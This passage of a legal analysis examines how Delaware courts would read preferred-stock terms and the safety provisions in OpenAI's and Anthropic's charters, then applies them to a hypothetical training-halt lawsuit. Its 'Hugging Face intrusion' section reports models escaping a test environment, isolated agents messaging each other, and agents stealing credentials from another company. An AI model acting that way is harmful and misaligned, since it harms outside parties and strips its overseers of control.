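In *Avatex*, Veasey presented the clear-expression rule as the general approach to preferred stock. He reserved contra proferentem for a "hopeless ambiguity" that was the corporate drafter's fault and could mislead a reasonable investor. He did not have to choose between the two rules because he found the Avatex charter clear.

Under this ranking, both rules seem to apply to a hopelessly ambiguous preference, since the charter has also failed to express it clearly. Veasey gave a partial answer in a footnote, where he described the Kaiser mistake as a "patent drafting error" in a term that protected the preferred stock, and said that it did not concern the creation of preferred stock rights. On that view, the clear-expression rule would govern whether a right exists, and contra proferentem would govern how an existing right works. Kaiser would fall under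 contra proferentem because nobody doubted that the PRIDES would convert into something.

The distinction is attractive but hard to apply, because lawyers can describe most disputes either way. The Series B holders in *Cedarview* plainly had a right to consent to new debt. A lawyer could argue that only the scope of that right was unclear, as in Kaiser's case, or that the holders were claiming a separate right to consent to accruing interest, which their terms did not clearly express.

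Strine addressed the conflict openly in the Morgan Joseph case. He imagined a dispute in which the preferred holders have a reasonable reading, the company can fairly say the text is unclear, and there is no outside evidence. In a footnote, he asked "who wins?" if "a certificate can be read to either give special rights" or not. He admitted that he found the rules hard to reconcile in that situation, which he thought was the usual one. He was troubled that other investors, who also rely on the charter, could lose money if a court granted preferences based on an ambiguous text. Contra proferentem rests on the assumption that the careless drafter bears the loss. In a dispute between classes of stock, the loss often falls on the common holders, who may not have written the term either.

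He was more definite about cases with outside evidence, writing that the preferred holders should lose unless that evidence clearly resolves the ambiguity in their favor. Together with his doubts about cases without such evidence, this oddly means that holders with a little inconclusive evidence would lose, while holders with none could still win under contra proferentem. A court that wanted consistent results would probably have to treat the clear-expression rule as decisive in both situations or in neither.

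The order of steps is more definite for the presumption in favor of majority rule, which the Supreme Court applied in *Centaur*. Strine recalled that the Court of Chancery treated this presumption as a "deadlock breaker" in *Harrah's Entertainment v. JCC Holding* (2002). The judge first reviews all the admissible evidence. If a restriction on voting rights is still ambiguous, the judge chooses the reading that restricts those rights least, unless clear and convincing evidence supports the restriction. The same approach would suit the clear-expression rule, but it would leave open what to do with contra proferentem.

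None of these opinions resolves which rule controls when there is no useful evidence. *Cedarview* quoted Strine's question six years later and also left it open. The opinions also don't address how the two rules apply to a charter term that limits the company without giving any class of stock a special right. The case for the clear-expression rule is weaker there, but the case for contra proferentem is also somewhat weaker if the person invoking the term did not buy stock in reliance on it.

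### A sale for $50 million

An invented example shows how much money can depend on the choice. A bakery chain sells one million preferred shares to the public at $10 each, and its founders hold one million common shares. The preferred stock cannot convert into common. The charter says that if someone buys the company, each preferred share "shall receive $10 and then participate equally with each common share, up to $20".

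A buyer pays $50 million. The preferred holders collect their first $10 million, which leaves $40 million, or $20 for each of the two million shares. The charter does not make clear whether "up to $20" limits everything a preferred share receives or only the amount it gets by participating.

| Meaning of "up to $20" | Preferred holders receive | Common holders receive |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total payment | $20 million | $30 million |
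| Limit on participation only | $30 million | $20 million |

If both readings are reasonable, the company's lawyers wrote the term, and no outside evidence helps, the two rules lead to different results. Under contra proferentem, the judge reads the term against the company, and the preferred holders receive $30 million. Under the clear-expression rule, they receive $20 million, because the charter has not clearly given them the last $10 million. The distinction in the *Avatex* footnote does not settle the matter, because the preferred holders would argue that their right to participate is clear and only its size is in doubt, while the founders would argue that every dollar of a preference has to be clear.

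Small changes to the facts would remove the conflict. If the company had sold the stock with a brochure promising "up to three times your money", a judge could rely on the brochure without needing a tie-breaker. If a venture capital fund had bought all the preferred stock and its own lawyers had written the term, contra proferentem would count against the fund, and the founders would get $30 million under both rules.

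### When the charter is silent

Every Delaware contract, including the terms of preferred stock, contains an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. West explains in *The 'Officious Bystander' and the Implied Covenant of Good Faith* that Delaware courts mainly use the covenant to fill gaps. He therefore thinks the name is misleading, since it suggests a general duty to behave decently.

The judge first works out what the contract expressly covers, to see whether it has a gap. If it does, the judge decides whether to fill it and with what. The judge can add only terms that the parties would have agreed to at the start if they had thought about the question. The Delaware Supreme Court reserves the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing for developments that the parties could not have anticipated, not for things they simply failed to consider. The covenant can also supply terms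 so obvious that nobody would have bothered to write them down.

Existing law already answers some questions that a contract appears to leave open. For example, a contract might restrict a company's "affiliates" without mentioning affiliates that the company acquires later. According to West, a court can read the word to include them under Delaware precedent, so it does not need to add a term.

Unclear wording does not create a gap for the implied covenant to fill. In *Cedarview*, the court dismissed the Series B holders' implied covenant claim but let their contract claim continue. The charter terms addressed, if unclearly, what debt the company could take on, and their detailed limits and exceptions showed that the drafters had considered the subject. A plaintiff who says a term is vague should therefore argue about what it means rather than ask the court to write another one.

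Courts are especially reluctant to add a protection that investors could have bargained for, because doing so would burden other stockholders with a right that nobody had agreed to grant. The Footprint litigation shows how far courts take this reasoning.

In 2019 and early 2020, about eighty friends-and-family investors bought Class A preferred stock in Footprint International, a maker of biodegradable food packaging, at $25,000 a share. Under a governance agreement, the company could not change the rights of that stock, "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", without the approval of a board majority that included a director chosen by the Class A holders. This wording was much like the phrase that won the case for the preferred stockholders in *Avatex*, but the power to consent belonged to a director, not to the investors.

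In November 2020, three institutional investors put $150 million into Footprint and became some of the largest Class A holders. *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* (Laster, 2026) recounts from the complaint that the company repeatedly amended the governance agreement over the next few years without telling the early investors. Several amendments let it issue new stock that ranked ahead of theirs. A planned merger collapsed in December 2022 and left Footprint short of cash. In April 2023 the board approved a financing in which the institutions received another new class of stock and exchanged their Class A shares for a better version. The agreement lost all its Class A protections, and the Class A holders lost their director, who appears to have voted for the changes.

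Unlike the early investors, other investors could block the deal themselves, and the company paid for their consent. It agreed to use the new money to buy back $10 million of stock from one of them and $35 million from the Koch family.

They sued, and on April 30, 2026 Laster dismissed their contract claims. They had argued that the agreement implicitly required the Class A director to act for the Class A holders and to vote against anything that would harm them. Delaware law already settled whom the director had to serve, because directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders. An extra duty to one class would have given the director conflicting duties.

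The investors also claimed an implied veto of their own. Laster tested this claim with a device from a 1939 English case, in which a judge imagined an "officious bystander" interrupting the negotiations to suggest the missing term. If the term is implied, both sides would answer "Of course!" Here, he thought, the other parties would have said something like, "You already have these protections, so why do you need more?", or at least wanted something in return. The early investors had bargained for a director's vote, and the court would not turn that into a stockholder vote.

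They also argued that the institutions had to use their powers under the agreement in a way that preserved the Class A rights. The implied covenant does limit how a party uses a discretionary power, but as West describes the ruling, a party may act in its own interest as long as it doesn't use the power maliciously, with no justification connected to the purpose of the contract. Footprint needed money and might have failed without it, so the defendants had a legitimate reason to approve the deal, even if another financing might have treated the Class A holders better.

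The governance agreement was not a charter, but the covenant works the same way for both. The investors' main difficulty was that they had knowingly negotiated weak protection, and a court can more easily fill a gap the parties didn't foresee than strengthen a term they agreed on.

### Acts that are lawful but inequitable

A company that wins on the text of its charter must still pass a separate test of equity. The standard citation for that test is *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), which Veasey summarized in *Avatex* as holding that directors may not amend a bylaw inequitably even if the law permits the amendment. He took no view on whether *Schnell* applied to the Avatex merger.

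This kind of review does not depend on finding an ambiguity or a gap, and it does not add anything to the contract.

Footprint's early investors did better with their claims for breach of fiduciary duty, which Laster had set aside for a separate decision. The law firm Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Cram-Down Financing and Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the court then applied "entire fairness", its most demanding standard, under which the defendants normally have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Five of the ten directors had conflicts of interest, including an officer whose job depended on the deal. The company had also offered the new stock to its other investors, but the lead investors had already allocated 90% of it, and the others had three weeks to decide. The financing could therefore still be unfair even though it broke no express or implied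 promise.

The outcome depended on those conflicts. If a charter has no term on stopping AI training, a stockholder who wants the training stopped would need to show similar conflicts, such as directors who stood to gain personally from continuing it.

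## How would a court read the safety terms already in AI companies' charters?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations with safety terms in their charters. Those terms mostly determine who chooses the directors, whose consent the company needs for certain changes, and what directors may consider. Neither charter contains a duty to stop training, based on descriptions by regulators, the companies and outside readers.

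### Which document holds the term

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit LLC into a PBC. The OpenAI nonprofit controls the new company through a special class of shares, the Class N common stock. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for certain commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these commitments in an agreement with the nonprofit dated October 27, the day before the PBC filed its charter.

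A promise in that agreement is not a charter term. It binds only the parties, who can end the agreement if both consent in writing, and disputes go to a San Francisco court instead of the Court of Chancery. A charter term limits the board's legal authority until the company amends or replaces the charter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main safety commitments are spread over several kinds of document:

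| Company | Commitment | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Charter, Article III |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit must approve certain acts | Charter, Article IV |
| OpenAI | Safety committee oversees model development and deployment | Resolution of the nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI | Safety committee approves safety-related actions | Contract between the nonprofit and the PBC |
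| OpenAI | Stop competing with a safer project that is ahead | "OpenAI Charter", a web page |
| OpenAI | Stop development at a critical level of capability | Preparedness Framework, a company policy |
| Anthropic | Develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit | Charter |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most of the directors | Charter |
| Anthropic | Extra safety measures as AI speeds up research | Responsible Scaling Policy, a company policy |

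The "OpenAI Charter" is not a corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The PBC agreed to publish the document. However, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates critical of the change, points out that the promise is missing from the PBC's certificate of incorporation and would legally bind the PBC only if it were included there.

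In 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing under its Preparedness Framework when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume because the framework is its own policy.

### What counts as a safety issue

The California agreement describes the charter's main safety term as requiring the PBC's directors to "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On these issues, directors may not consider the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. Without such a term, they would have to balance those interests against the mission under section 365. Not For Private Gain had argued in May 2025 that only a change in the certificate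 could put the mission first.

A stockholder might argue that the term is invalid, because section 365 requires PBC directors to balance competing interests and a charter cannot contradict the statute. The agreement calls the term "consistent with Section 141(a)", which lets a charter change how the board manages the company. The Court of Chancery's first ruling on PBC directors' duties, in July 2026, did not involve a term like this, so the term's validity is still unsettled.

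If the term is valid, a judge has to decide what it covers. The agreement does not define "safety and security issues", and by September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. A judge would start from the charter's exact wording, which matters because the Delaware and California descriptions of the term differ. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes it as covering issues related to the enterprise "and its technology", words that the California description lacks.

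The term gives no class of stock a special right and takes no vote away from the majority, so the ordinary reading that the Delaware Supreme Court used in *Stream TV* fits it best. Read that way, the phrase is broad. Both states' officials describe it as also expressly including the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee. This committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development normally includes training and testing.

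The phrase must have limits, though. If every decision about training were a safety issue, the directors of an AI company would hardly ever balance interests, and the drafters would have had no reason to confine the term to safety and security. A court would probably reach these results:

- **Releasing a model with dangerous abilities:** covered.
- **Testing such a model inside the company:** covered, since the purpose of the test is to measure a danger.
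- **Continuing a training run after a warning sign:** probably covered.
- **Setting the budget or schedule of an ordinary run:** doubtful, because the decision is mainly commercial even if the run carries some risk.

If the judge found the phrase ambiguous, the California agreement could be evidence of what the phrase means. In the Commerzbank case, the Delaware Supreme Court relied partly on what the bank had told its regulators. OpenAI likewise described its charter to a regulator, and anyone who later bought its stock could have read the description.

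### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows why it matters whether the term covers more than releases. In May, models that OpenAI was training found a way to reach the internet without authorization. AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart also began exchanging messages. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain's report, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability but advised that stopping the test "was not required".

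The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

Reading the term as limited to releases is hard to defend. That reading would exclude the attack because it came out of internal testing, but models that escape a test environment and break into another company raise a security issue in the ordinary sense of the words. So does the decision to resume the test.

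A plaintiff would have more trouble with the question of who made the decisions. The agreement describes the term as governing what the PBC's directors consider, but Not For Private Gain attributes the decisions in this sequence to OpenAI employees. Whether the board or the safety committee took any part is not public. In the *ION* case, a clause about sales by a subsidiary did not cover a sale by its parent, and a judge could likewise hold that a rule for directors does not directly govern employees.

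The plaintiff could answer that employees act on authority the board has delegated, so the same limit applies to them. This argument is reasonable, but a judge would have to infer that the limit covers employees from a text that mentions only directors. A claim that the directors failed to supervise the tests would fall under the *Caremark* doctrine, which has its own demanding standard.

If the directors had instead met on July 7 and voted to resume, they would have broken the term only by considering something other than the mission. They could say that OpenAI needs to test hacking ability to learn what its models can do, or that it can serve the mission only if it keeps up with less careful rivals. They might even say they considered revenue because it pays for the mission, although a judge might be skeptical. To win, the plaintiff would need evidence of a forbidden motive, such as minutes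 showing that the directors feared a delay would lower the share price.

OpenAI's term limits what directors may consider, which removes some of the reasons a board might give for continuing. It does not require a halt, so directors who sincerely believe that continuing serves the mission can still vote to continue.

### The committee that can halt a release

Under the California agreement, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order steps to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

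The agreement refers to two other documents for the details. One is a written consent that the nonprofit's board signed on September 15, 2024, which sets out the committee's authority. The other is a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The PBC and the nonprofit had to give the contract to California's attorney general, but as of September 2026 neither document was public.

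The charter term mentions the committee's decisions only to say what directors may consider when those decisions are involved, so a judge would be unlikely to read it as creating a power to halt. If the PBC released a model over the committee's objection, the nonprofit would therefore sue mainly for breach of contract, and its remedies would depend on the contract's terms. The two companies could also amend the contract without amending the charter, although they would have to send any material amendment to the attorney general.

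It is uncertain whether the committee could stop a training run. The words "up to and including" suggest that halting a release is the strongest measure available, and stopping a run is arguably stronger. But the committee oversees development as well as deployment, and a training run could be one of the "PBC actions relating to safety and security" that need its approval. The answer may be in the unpublished contract.

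### Could a merger remove OpenAI's safety term?

The agreement quotes the Class N protections from the charter. As long as the nonprofit holds the stock, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of acts. One is to "amend any provision of Article III", which contains the mission and, according to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, the safety term. Another is to "amend, supplement or otherwise modify" any part of the charter or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", but only if the change would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the rights of the Class N holder.

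Because these are special rights of one class of stock, the clear-expression rule applies in full. The general clause mentions mergers, so it is stronger than the bare "or otherwise" that failed in *Sullivan*. If OpenAI merged with a subsidiary and survived with a charter that weakened the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, the nonprofit would clearly have a veto.

A merger in which OpenAI disappeared would be harder to block. In *Avatex*, Veasey relied on the words "consolidation" and "repeal" to show that the veto covered the disappearance of the company and its charter. OpenAI's clause has neither word, and its reference to mergers would still serve a purpose if it covered only mergers that OpenAI survives. A judge could conclude that ending a document does not "modify" it. The nonprofit would reply that replacing a charter with a worse one modifies the holder's rights, whatever happens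 to the old document. The nonprofit's reading seems more sensible, but Noble warned in *Benchmark* that holders who depart from the *Avatex* wording may have little protection. In a conversion like The Trade Desk's, the nonprofit could rely only on the words "or otherwise".

The requirement of harm narrows the clause further. Avatex's preferred holders had to show material harm, but not that they were hurt more than other stockholders. OpenAI's nonprofit must show that it is hurt more, because its clause requires disproportionate harm. The harm must also affect the nonprofit "in its capacity as a holder" of Class N stock, so damage to its charitable work or to its ordinary shares, which were worth about 26% of the company in October 2025, would not count.

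These limits may allow a merger to remove the safety term without the Class N holder's approval. Suppose a merger preserves every Class N right but leaves the safety term out of the new charter. The approval right for Article III requires no proof of harm, but the quoted words do not mention mergers, and under *Warner*, "amend" alone would not cover this one. A judge might also infer that the drafters left mergers out on purpose, since the general clause mentions them. The general clause might not cover this merger either, because it requires harm to Class N rights, and the safety term limits directors without giving the Class N holder any rights.

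The nonprofit's best reply is that the right to approve changes to Article III is itself a Class N right, and that a merger designed to avoid that approval harms the right. It could also rely on a clause that requires its approval for any "Deemed Liquidation Event". Startup charters usually define that term to include mergers that transfer control, but not reorganizations that leave the same owners in place.

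The nonprofit appoints all of the PBC's directors and a merger needs the board's approval, so the gap is less dangerous than it looks. It might matter more for outside oversight. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the mission or a material cut in Class N rights. If a merger needed no consent, this requirement might not apply, though dropping the safety term would arguably still break the agreement. Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the PBC's charter between the restructuring and September 2026, and calls on OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive its planned IPO.

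### Anthropic's exact votes and broad purpose

Anthropic relies more on control of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to list its shares on a stock exchange, describes a class of stock, Class T, held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The stock generally lets the Trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the authorized board seats. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, describes the same right.

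A judge would have little trouble enforcing a right of this kind, because it specifies who holds the power, what the holder can do and how much of the board it covers. If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the Trust had elected, the judge could decide the case without taking a view on whether AI is dangerous.

Earlier versions of the charter are just as exact about changes to the Trust's powers. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 AI Lab Watch post, quotes the thresholds that would apply from November 2025. Changing the Class T terms would take either 85% of the general voting power, excluding Class T stock, or separate votes of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred and 75% of the other voting preferred. At least 75% of the board would also have to agree. Wording this exact should easily meet the *Centaur* standard for supermajority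 terms.

The purpose is much vaguer. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The original 2021 version referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in copies of the company's filings. A plaintiff could argue that a reckless training run is not responsible development. But the stated purpose is still to develop AI, and it includes no test a judge could use to decide when development stops being responsible. Under section 365 and the July 2026 ruling, a court would mostly leave that judgment to the directors.

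Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) also thought that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to explain what a public benefit purpose can do. Elon Musk offered so much that, in Gadinis's view, even directors who distrusted him would have breached their duties by refusing. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. By the same logic, Anthropic's purpose would help protect a board that chose to stop training at great cost, but it would not force an unwilling board to stop.

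### Does Anthropic's charter require a halt?

Two outside readings of Anthropic's charter mention no duty to stop training. The AI Lab Watch post lists everything its author considered non-standard in the 2024 version: the public benefit, the Class T terms, the makeup of the board and the rules for amendments. The author was not a corporate lawyer, but a halt duty would have been hard to miss. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which is based on the version in force in early October 2026, doesn't mention such a duty either, though it deals mainly with who controls the company.

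Anthropic has since published newer text. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's October filing included five charter and bylaw documents. Anthropic filed the certificate again in November. Neither outside reading covers those versions, so a reader would have to check the exhibits to learn whether the charter for the public company is different.

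One term that loops describes does depend on how capable a model is. Anthropic must notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The term requires only notice, though the trustees could then try to prevent the transfer through the directors they elect.

Anthropic's more specific trigger is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which, like OpenAI's framework, is not part of the charter. Extra safety rules take effect if the company meets the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company warned in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" that definition. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October filing that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to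 the whole industry.

If the trustees wanted Anthropic to stop training, their main power under the charter would be to replace the Class T directors with people who would vote to stop. Those directors would still have to balance the interests that section 365 lists. The founders could push back, because the filings provide for a Class F share that would give them 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters once the company goes public. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

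## How would a court likely read an ambiguous training-halt clause?

Neither OpenAI's charter nor Anthropic's appears to contain a duty to stop training, so a hypothetical lawsuit can show how the Delaware decisions might apply to the specimen clause.

Halden AI is an imaginary Delaware PBC whose shares do not trade on an exchange. Its charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. The charter also contains the specimen clause, which requires Halden to halt "frontier training" if its models "pose a catastrophic risk", until "adequate safeguards are in place". A majority vote can amend the charter.

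- **March 2:** Halden's evaluators report that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks without help. That crosses a danger threshold in the company's published safety framework, which calls the threshold "severe".
- **March 9:** The directors hear from the evaluators and an outside expert. They limit the model to forty employees and conclude that the risk is serious but not catastrophic.
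- **March 10:** Halden Compute, a wholly owned subsidiary that owns the data centers, continues reinforcement learning on the model, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Halden's own engineers designed the run, which has six weeks left.
- **March 20:** Halden announces that it will merge into a new company whose charter has no halt clause.
- **March 27:** Ruth Whitlock, who owns 0.5% of Halden's stock, asks the Court of Chancery to stop the run and the merger.

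Every prediction about Whitlock's case is an inference from analogous cases, and the percentages are rough judgments.

### Who can sue, and for what

Under section 124 of the DGCL, a corporation's act is not invalid merely because it lacked the power to act. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* allows three kinds of lawsuit over a lack of power. A stockholder can ask for an injunction against the act. The corporation, or stockholders suing on its behalf, can recover losses from the directors or officers responsible. The Attorney General can sue to dissolve the corporation or to stop its unauthorized business. People outside Halden whom the model endangers cannot bring any of these suits, so they would have to persuade the Attorney General to act.

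If Halden had rented computers for the run, the judge could also set aside the rental contract, provided that everyone who signed it was a party to the lawsuit and setting it aside was equitable. The judge could award the owner of the computers compensation for its losses, but not for the profits it expected.

A plaintiff who waits can lose most of these options. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau*, decided by Noble (2012), a transit agency that had owned stock in SRA International claimed that SRA's charter entitled all common stockholders to equal payment per share in a merger, and that one of them, Ernst Volgenau, had received something different. The agency asked for an injunction but dropped the request, and the merger closed. Noble held that section 124 then barred the agency from attacking the merger as invalid. The agency could still sue the directors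 for approving a merger that violated the charter, which Noble compared to causing a company to break the law.

A writer on a Widener Law blog was surprised by this use of section 124, having thought the section covered only claims that an act was beyond the corporation's powers. If that view is right, Whitlock could enforce the clause as a contract without relying on section 124. Either way, she would need an injunction, because a court cannot usefully undo a training run after it ends.

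Suing the directors after a forbidden training run would achieve little. Noble noted that outside the sale of a company, the harm from an unauthorized act usually falls on the corporation. A stockholder would therefore have to sue on the corporation's behalf, and any money recovered would go to the corporation. The run might also make Halden richer, leaving no loss to recover.

Section 367 requires stockholders to own at least 2% of the stock to sue directors for failing to balance a PBC's interests, and Whitlock owns less than that. But the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* applies that threshold only to actions "to enforce the balancing requirement". Whitlock claims that the charter prohibited the run, however well the directors balanced Halden's interests. Halden would argue that this is really a balancing claim, and its argument would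 be stronger the more she relied on the company's public benefit. The statute's wording supports Whitlock, so section 367 probably would not stop the case (80%).

She would also need lawyers willing to take the case. Lawyers in such cases often depend on a fee for benefiting the company, which they can lose on appeal. The Moelis plaintiff's lawyers had won $6 million, but Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) reports that the reversal eliminated both the award and the benefit it was based on. A lawyer who stopped a profitable training run might struggle to show that the company had benefited.

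### Void acts, voidable acts and delay

Hoggatt and colleagues note that the Delaware Supreme Court's Moelis decision, written by Justice Gary Traynor, affects how long a stockholder can wait to challenge a company's act. If the act is voidable, it takes effect unless a court sets it aside, and the company can defend it by showing that the plaintiff waited too long. That defense isn't available for a void act, which never has legal effect. Under Traynor's test, an act is voidable unless the challenger shows that the company had "no lawful means" of reaching the same result.

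Halden could have continued training lawfully if it had first removed the halt from its charter, so the training run looks voidable. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a bylaw that exceeds a charter limit, although it notes that a footnote in *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* (2024) describes invalid bylaws as void from the start.

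Whitlock could also argue that Halden's run is void. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) quotes a passage from the Moelis decision that counts acts "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" as void. That passage is hard to reconcile with the test in Moelis, since a company can usually amend its charter to allow a prohibited act. A judge would probably follow the test and treat the run as voidable (75%), especially since a clause this vague does not specifically prohibit much.

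Voidability would also help Halden because, as Laster explains, a company can fix a voidable act, for example by ratifying it. If the directors and a majority of the voting stock wanted the run to continue, they could delete the clause and approve what Halden had already done. The case might then end before the judge interpreted the clause.

Whitlock sued 18 days after the board's decision, so her claim should not fail for delay. The Moelis plaintiff waited almost nine years. *Del. Supreme Court Provides Corporations With New Tools to Fight Facial Challenges* (Cabin, Feldman and Herrold, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court applied a three-year limit by analogy, counted from the day the company signed the agreement, and presumed that the delay had harmed the company. The agreement's continuing effects did not restart the three-year period, although continuing unlawful acts can. Each new training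 run during a required halt looks more like a new unlawful act than a continuing effect of an old one. A plaintiff seeking an injunction against a six-week run would still have to sue much sooner than three years.

Halden might instead attack the clause by arguing that a charter cannot take away such a central board power. Strine left room for this argument in *Jones Apparel* when he warned that "more serious intrusions on core director duties" could be invalid. Laster reads the Moelis decision to mean that a charter can restrict any of the board's core powers. He also thinks it lets a charter modify directors' fiduciary duties, so Halden's directors could not easily claim that their duties required them to ignore the halt. He drew both conclusions partly from what the Supreme Court didn't say, and in a case where both sides wanted him to approve a settlement. Even so, a court would probably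 uphold the clause (85%).

### What Whitlock must show before trial

Whitlock would ask for a preliminary injunction because a trial would come too late. Under the test Veasey set out in the Kaiser case, Whitlock would need to show a reasonable probability of winning, irreparable harm without the order, and a balance of equities in her favor. Ambiguity therefore weakens her request unless an interpretive rule resolves it for her, as contra proferentem did for the Kaiser investors.

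She would not have to wait for a stockholder vote on the merger. Veasey was willing to decide *Avatex* before the vote because the board had publicly said it intended to merge and had filed preliminary documents with regulators. In the Kaiser case, the Court of Chancery let the stockholders vote but blocked the amendment from taking effect. A judge could treat Halden's merger the same way.

The parties would read the clause as follows:

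| Subject | Halden's narrow reading | Whitlock's broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Frontier training" | Building a new model at the largest scale | Any training that makes a leading model more capable |
| "The Corporation shall halt" | Halden stops its own runs | Halden stops every run it controls |
| "Pose a catastrophic risk" | The board finds such a risk | The evidence shows such a risk, whatever the board thinks |
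| "Until adequate safeguards are in place" | Until the board is satisfied | Until the safeguards match the risk by an objective standard |
| Mergers, which the clause does not mention | The halt ends with the old charter | Halden cannot merge its way out of a halt that is already due |

### Is reinforcement learning "frontier training"?

Halden would argue that AI developers distinguish pretraining, in which a new model learns from an enormous body of text, from the later stages that refine it. On this view, "frontier training" means the huge runs that produce new models, and six weeks of reinforcement learning on a finished model is refinement.

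Whitlock has the better argument. Reinforcement learning is training in the ordinary sense, because it changes the model to make it better at its tasks. The rest of the clause also supports her, because the halt begins when an existing model is too dangerous. On Halden's reading, the company would have to stop building new models but could keep strengthening the dangerous one. Whitlock's reading still gives the word "frontier" a meaning, since it would exclude small or outdated models.

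The closest precedent is *Stream TV*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court gave the general words "other disposition" their ordinary meaning even though they did not mention the deal in dispute. By analogy, a judge would probably (70%) hold that the run is frontier training. That would be less likely if Halden's investor documents had consistently used "frontier training" to mean only pretraining.

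The word "frontier" has a different weakness because the frontier changes as stronger models are released. One of the model forms that Veasey compared with Kaiser's charter defined common stock as the stock existing on the date of the document. Kaiser's charter had no such date, which contributed to the confusion. The specimen clause likewise does not fix the frontier at the date of the charter or the date of the run. If competitors had since released much stronger models, Halden could argue that its own model was no longer at the frontier, however dangerous it was.

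### Is the subsidiary's run Halden's run?

A subsidiary is a separate legal person, and the clause imposes a duty only on "the Corporation". Halden would rely on the *ION* case, in which a limit on share sales by subsidiaries did not cover a sale by the parent, even if the parent structured the deal to avoid the limit. Whitlock would therefore gain little by proving that Halden used the subsidiary to get around the clause.

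Halden could add that drafters know how to cover subsidiaries. The Moelis agreement, as Laster reproduces it, restricted borrowing "by the Company or any of its Subsidiaries or Controlled Affiliates". The same list restricted issuing preferred stock without mentioning subsidiaries. The Goosehead agreement instead provided that the company "shall not permit" certain acts.

Whitlock's best answer is that the specimen clause requires Halden to halt "frontier training", not "its frontier training". Halden cannot stop a competitor's run, but it can order a wholly owned subsidiary to stop, so it would arguably breach its own duty by failing to give the order. The clause in *ION* depended on who issued or sold the shares, while the specimen clause requires the parent to bring about a halt.

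She could also argue that Halden itself was training the model because its engineers designed the run. That argument would avoid the question of subsidiaries, but it would require evidence about who controlled the work from day to day. It would not work against a subsidiary with its own engineers and its own copy of the model.

Given *ION*, Halden would be somewhat more likely to win this point than lose it (60%). Confidence in this estimate is low because *ION* concerned a stock preference, to which the clear-expression rule applied in full, and because the missing "its" gives a judge a defensible reason to rule for Whitlock.

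### Who decides that the risk is catastrophic?

The evaluators' report does not trigger the halt by itself. Section 102(d) would require the charter to mention the evaluation or the framework for that to happen, and Halden's charter mentions neither. The crossed threshold is evidence of a catastrophic risk, but it is weaker evidence than Whitlock would like because the framework describes the risk as "severe", not "catastrophic".

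Halden would argue that the board decides because section 141(a) gives it every decision that the charter does not assign to someone else. Halden would also ask the judge to apply section 365(b)'s lenient test for PBC directors, which the board's conduct at the March 9 meeting would probably pass.

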